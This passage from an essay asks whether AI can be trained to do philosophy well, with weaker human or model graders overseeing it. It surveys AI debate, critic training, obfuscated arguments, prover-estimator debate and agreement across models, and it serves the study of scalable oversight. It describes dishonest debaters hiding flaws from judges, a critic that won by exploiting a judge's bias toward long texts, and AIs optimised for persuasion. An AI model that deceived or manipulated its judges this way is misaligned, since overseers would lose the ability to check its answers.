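A different objection is that philosophical skill may not lead to truth. The ideal Kantian might reason as well as the ideal utilitarian, and graders who ignored their conclusions would have no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people know some substantive philosophical truths, and that enough skill might reveal moral truths just as enough competence in biology reveals that evolution happened. But biologists can check their conclusions against fossils and DNA, and the dispute is about whether skill is enough without such evidence.

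Experiments with weaker human raters could help test whether graders can train models to surpass them. Students could write critiques of some positions and rate other people's critiques of different ones, while experts rate all the critiques. If the students can correctly rank critiques that are much better than any they wrote, then at their level, recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. Researchers could repeat the test with graduate students, professional philosophers and models. But the test treats the experts' ratings as correct, so it couldn't show whether recognising good philosophy is still easier than doing it above the experts' level.

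### Using debate to help weaker judges

If graders can't recognise good philosophy unaided, other AIs might help them. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who won. The judge may be unable to check a whole answer, but the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step that the judge can check.

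For example, a judge might be impressed by the claim that premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument is already a moral claim. An opponent could ask whether someone who thinks nobody has any obligations could still accept premise 1. The answer is yes, and this question is much easier than the original one.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a model with a critic that argued against each solution. The model's accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the answer key peaked at about 77%. Adding the critic therefore closed roughly 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the answer key.

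The critic's arguments had a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. The researchers acknowledge that such limits can prevent a critic from explaining itself clearly. This would be a serious drawback in philosophy, where 150 words might be enough to criticise a claim about approval voting but not a long essay.

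Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers don't claim that the pattern extends to subjects where no program can check the answer. A judge can check a claim that a program fails on a given input by working through the code, but often has only intuitions for checking a philosophical critic's imaginary case.

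Debate can also help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the answers. The improvement is worthwhile, though 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. When models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

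### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even when the honest debater knows that the opponent is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, so the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

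Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is known to be composite but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number *X* and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*.
2. It has no prime factor greater than *X*.
3. So it has no prime factors.

At least one premise is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone in a real debate, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and that the opponent's failure to find the mistake therefore means little. The physics arguments were more troublesome because they looked like honest arguments.

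Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 10 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater may also have good reasons that are hard to explain. Long experience can justify an expert's confidence even if the expert can't write an argument whose every step a layperson can verify. Philosophers who sense that an argument is wrong before they can say why are in a similar position.

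*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and another, Bob, assigns each a probability. To win, Alice has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If Alice hides a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she can't show that any one of them is unreasonable.

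But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she has a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler method for the same class of problems, but it also requires stability.

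Many philosophical arguments may not be stable. Suppose an argument needs all 10 of its independent premises. If each premise has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that they are all true is about 60%. If each has a 90% probability, that falls to about 35%. A disagreement of five percentage points about each premise is therefore enough to make the argument fail, and philosophers can rarely estimate such probabilities that precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments like this anyway. That seems right, but it would leave a judge with little to say about a lot of philosophy.

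These methods also assume that the judge gets the smallest questions right. In the LMCA critique about freedom, the debate would quickly come down to whether the two people without legs are equally free, which is already a small question, and experts still disagree about it.

To measure how serious obfuscation is in philosophy, researchers could write sound arguments of 5, 20 and 100 steps, plant one invalid step in a copy of each, and have two models debate each argument's validity before a weaker judge. If the judge accepts the flawed copies more often as the arguments get longer, even with a critic's help, obfuscation is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

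### Agreement and plausibility

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs and trusting them where they agree, since AIs that track the truth should converge. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is correct about 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is correct 80% of the time, the same as a single model's answer.

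Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of model judges illustrate the difference. The researchers prompted some judges to start with a true belief about a subject and others with a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion.

| Panel of seven | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
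|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| A mixture of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Copies of one model tended to follow the majority, and gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Panels of different models did better, so their agreement is more informative. But different models still learn from much of the same text, which may be why they agree. People can also agree because of shared influences. The LMCA experts mostly agreed after discussion, but they had also worked together.

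A related objection is that the result of training a model to sound plausible depends on the standards of its first graders. People who begin without a clear idea of good philosophy can come to find incompatible traditions convincing. A philosopher trained in the analytic tradition, which values explicit arguments, may think an answer in the style of Jacques Derrida is bad philosophy, while Derrida's admirers may think the same of an answer that appeals only to logic and evidence. If either group graded the first AIs, every later generation could get better at satisfying that group's standards without getting closer to the truth.

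One reply is that developers can't avoid relying on what seems plausible. They can reward consistency or good method instead of plausible answers, but someone still has to find those standards plausible, and people rely on what seems right whenever they think. Critics can accept this and still object to using plausibility as the training target. They would rather train a model in a way that gives independent reason to expect competence, such as Shulman's plan, and only then check whether its answers seem plausible. That check is more informative if the model hasn't already learned what its graders like to hear.

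To address this objection, developers could start separate ladders with graders from different traditions, such as analytic philosophers, followers of Derrida and scholars of Buddhist philosophy. After a few generations, the AIs from each ladder would rate the same new arguments. If their ratings were closer together than the original graders' ratings, that would be some evidence that the ladders lead towards the truth. If they were further apart, developers would have to choose a tradition. Joe Carlsmith might mind this less, since he thinks there may be several reasonable ways to extend human ideas.

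### Wei Dai's warning

Wei Dai, a self-taught writer on AI and philosophy, worries that people won't notice if AI is bad at philosophy. In the post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators used to do very badly. Both lack good training data. But anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, artists understand the anatomy, and developers can take more photographs. People can't recognise good philosophy as easily, explain as clearly what makes it good, or produce more of it quickly.

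In the comments, one reader asks why AIs wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, through existing texts and human feedback. The reader expects people to notice if AIs lack this competence and not to give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The reader adds that if the problem is that bad philosophy can look good, bad economic policies can too, and so would rather work on evaluating AI in general.

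Dai replies that people could probably recover from a bad economic policy, but that philosophical mistakes may be harder to reverse if, for instance, people use advanced technology to lock in their current values. Dai also worries about AIs optimised for persuasion, because people may not know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.

Mathematicians can identify the faulty step in a wrong proof, which makes the comparison with mathematics weaker than it looks. Dai fears that apparent progress in philosophy could be worse than none, because many people might trust an AI that had improved only superficially, while hardly anyone would trust an obviously incompetent one.

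In a follow-up comment, Dai notes that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, but leading models still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three models said ten and GPT-4o said twelve. Those models are now old, and counting fingers has little to do with philosophy. Still, AI became better at producing something before it could reliably check it, which is the reverse of what the ladder requires.

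Researchers could test Dai's fear by showing people philosophical answers from a series of models and asking whether they would rely on each model's advice for an important decision. Experts would rate the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If people's trust rises much faster than the experts' ratings, the models are gaining influence faster than skill.

### Making philosophical questions scientific

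Some people want AI to extend science until it can answer questions that used to belong to philosophy, rather than depend on AI philosophers. They argue that philosophers tend to add more possible answers, while scientists sometimes confirm one that no philosopher had considered. For example, in one version of quantum mechanics, physicists predict what a particle will do by adding up contributions from every path it could take. In ethics, this approach might mean starting with the biology of human values instead of with moral theories.

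The obvious difficulty is the gap between "is" and "ought". A biologist might explain why people condemn cheating, but someone could accept the explanation and still ask whether cheating is wrong. The approach is more promising for questions about how minds work, where researchers can now examine the internals of AI systems as well as study people.

To find out whether a question is ready to be studied this way, researchers could ask philosophers on each side to write down beforehand which results would change their minds. Philosophers with rival theories of memory could probably name a few, but it is hard to think of a brain scan that would persuade a Kantian to accept utilitarianism.
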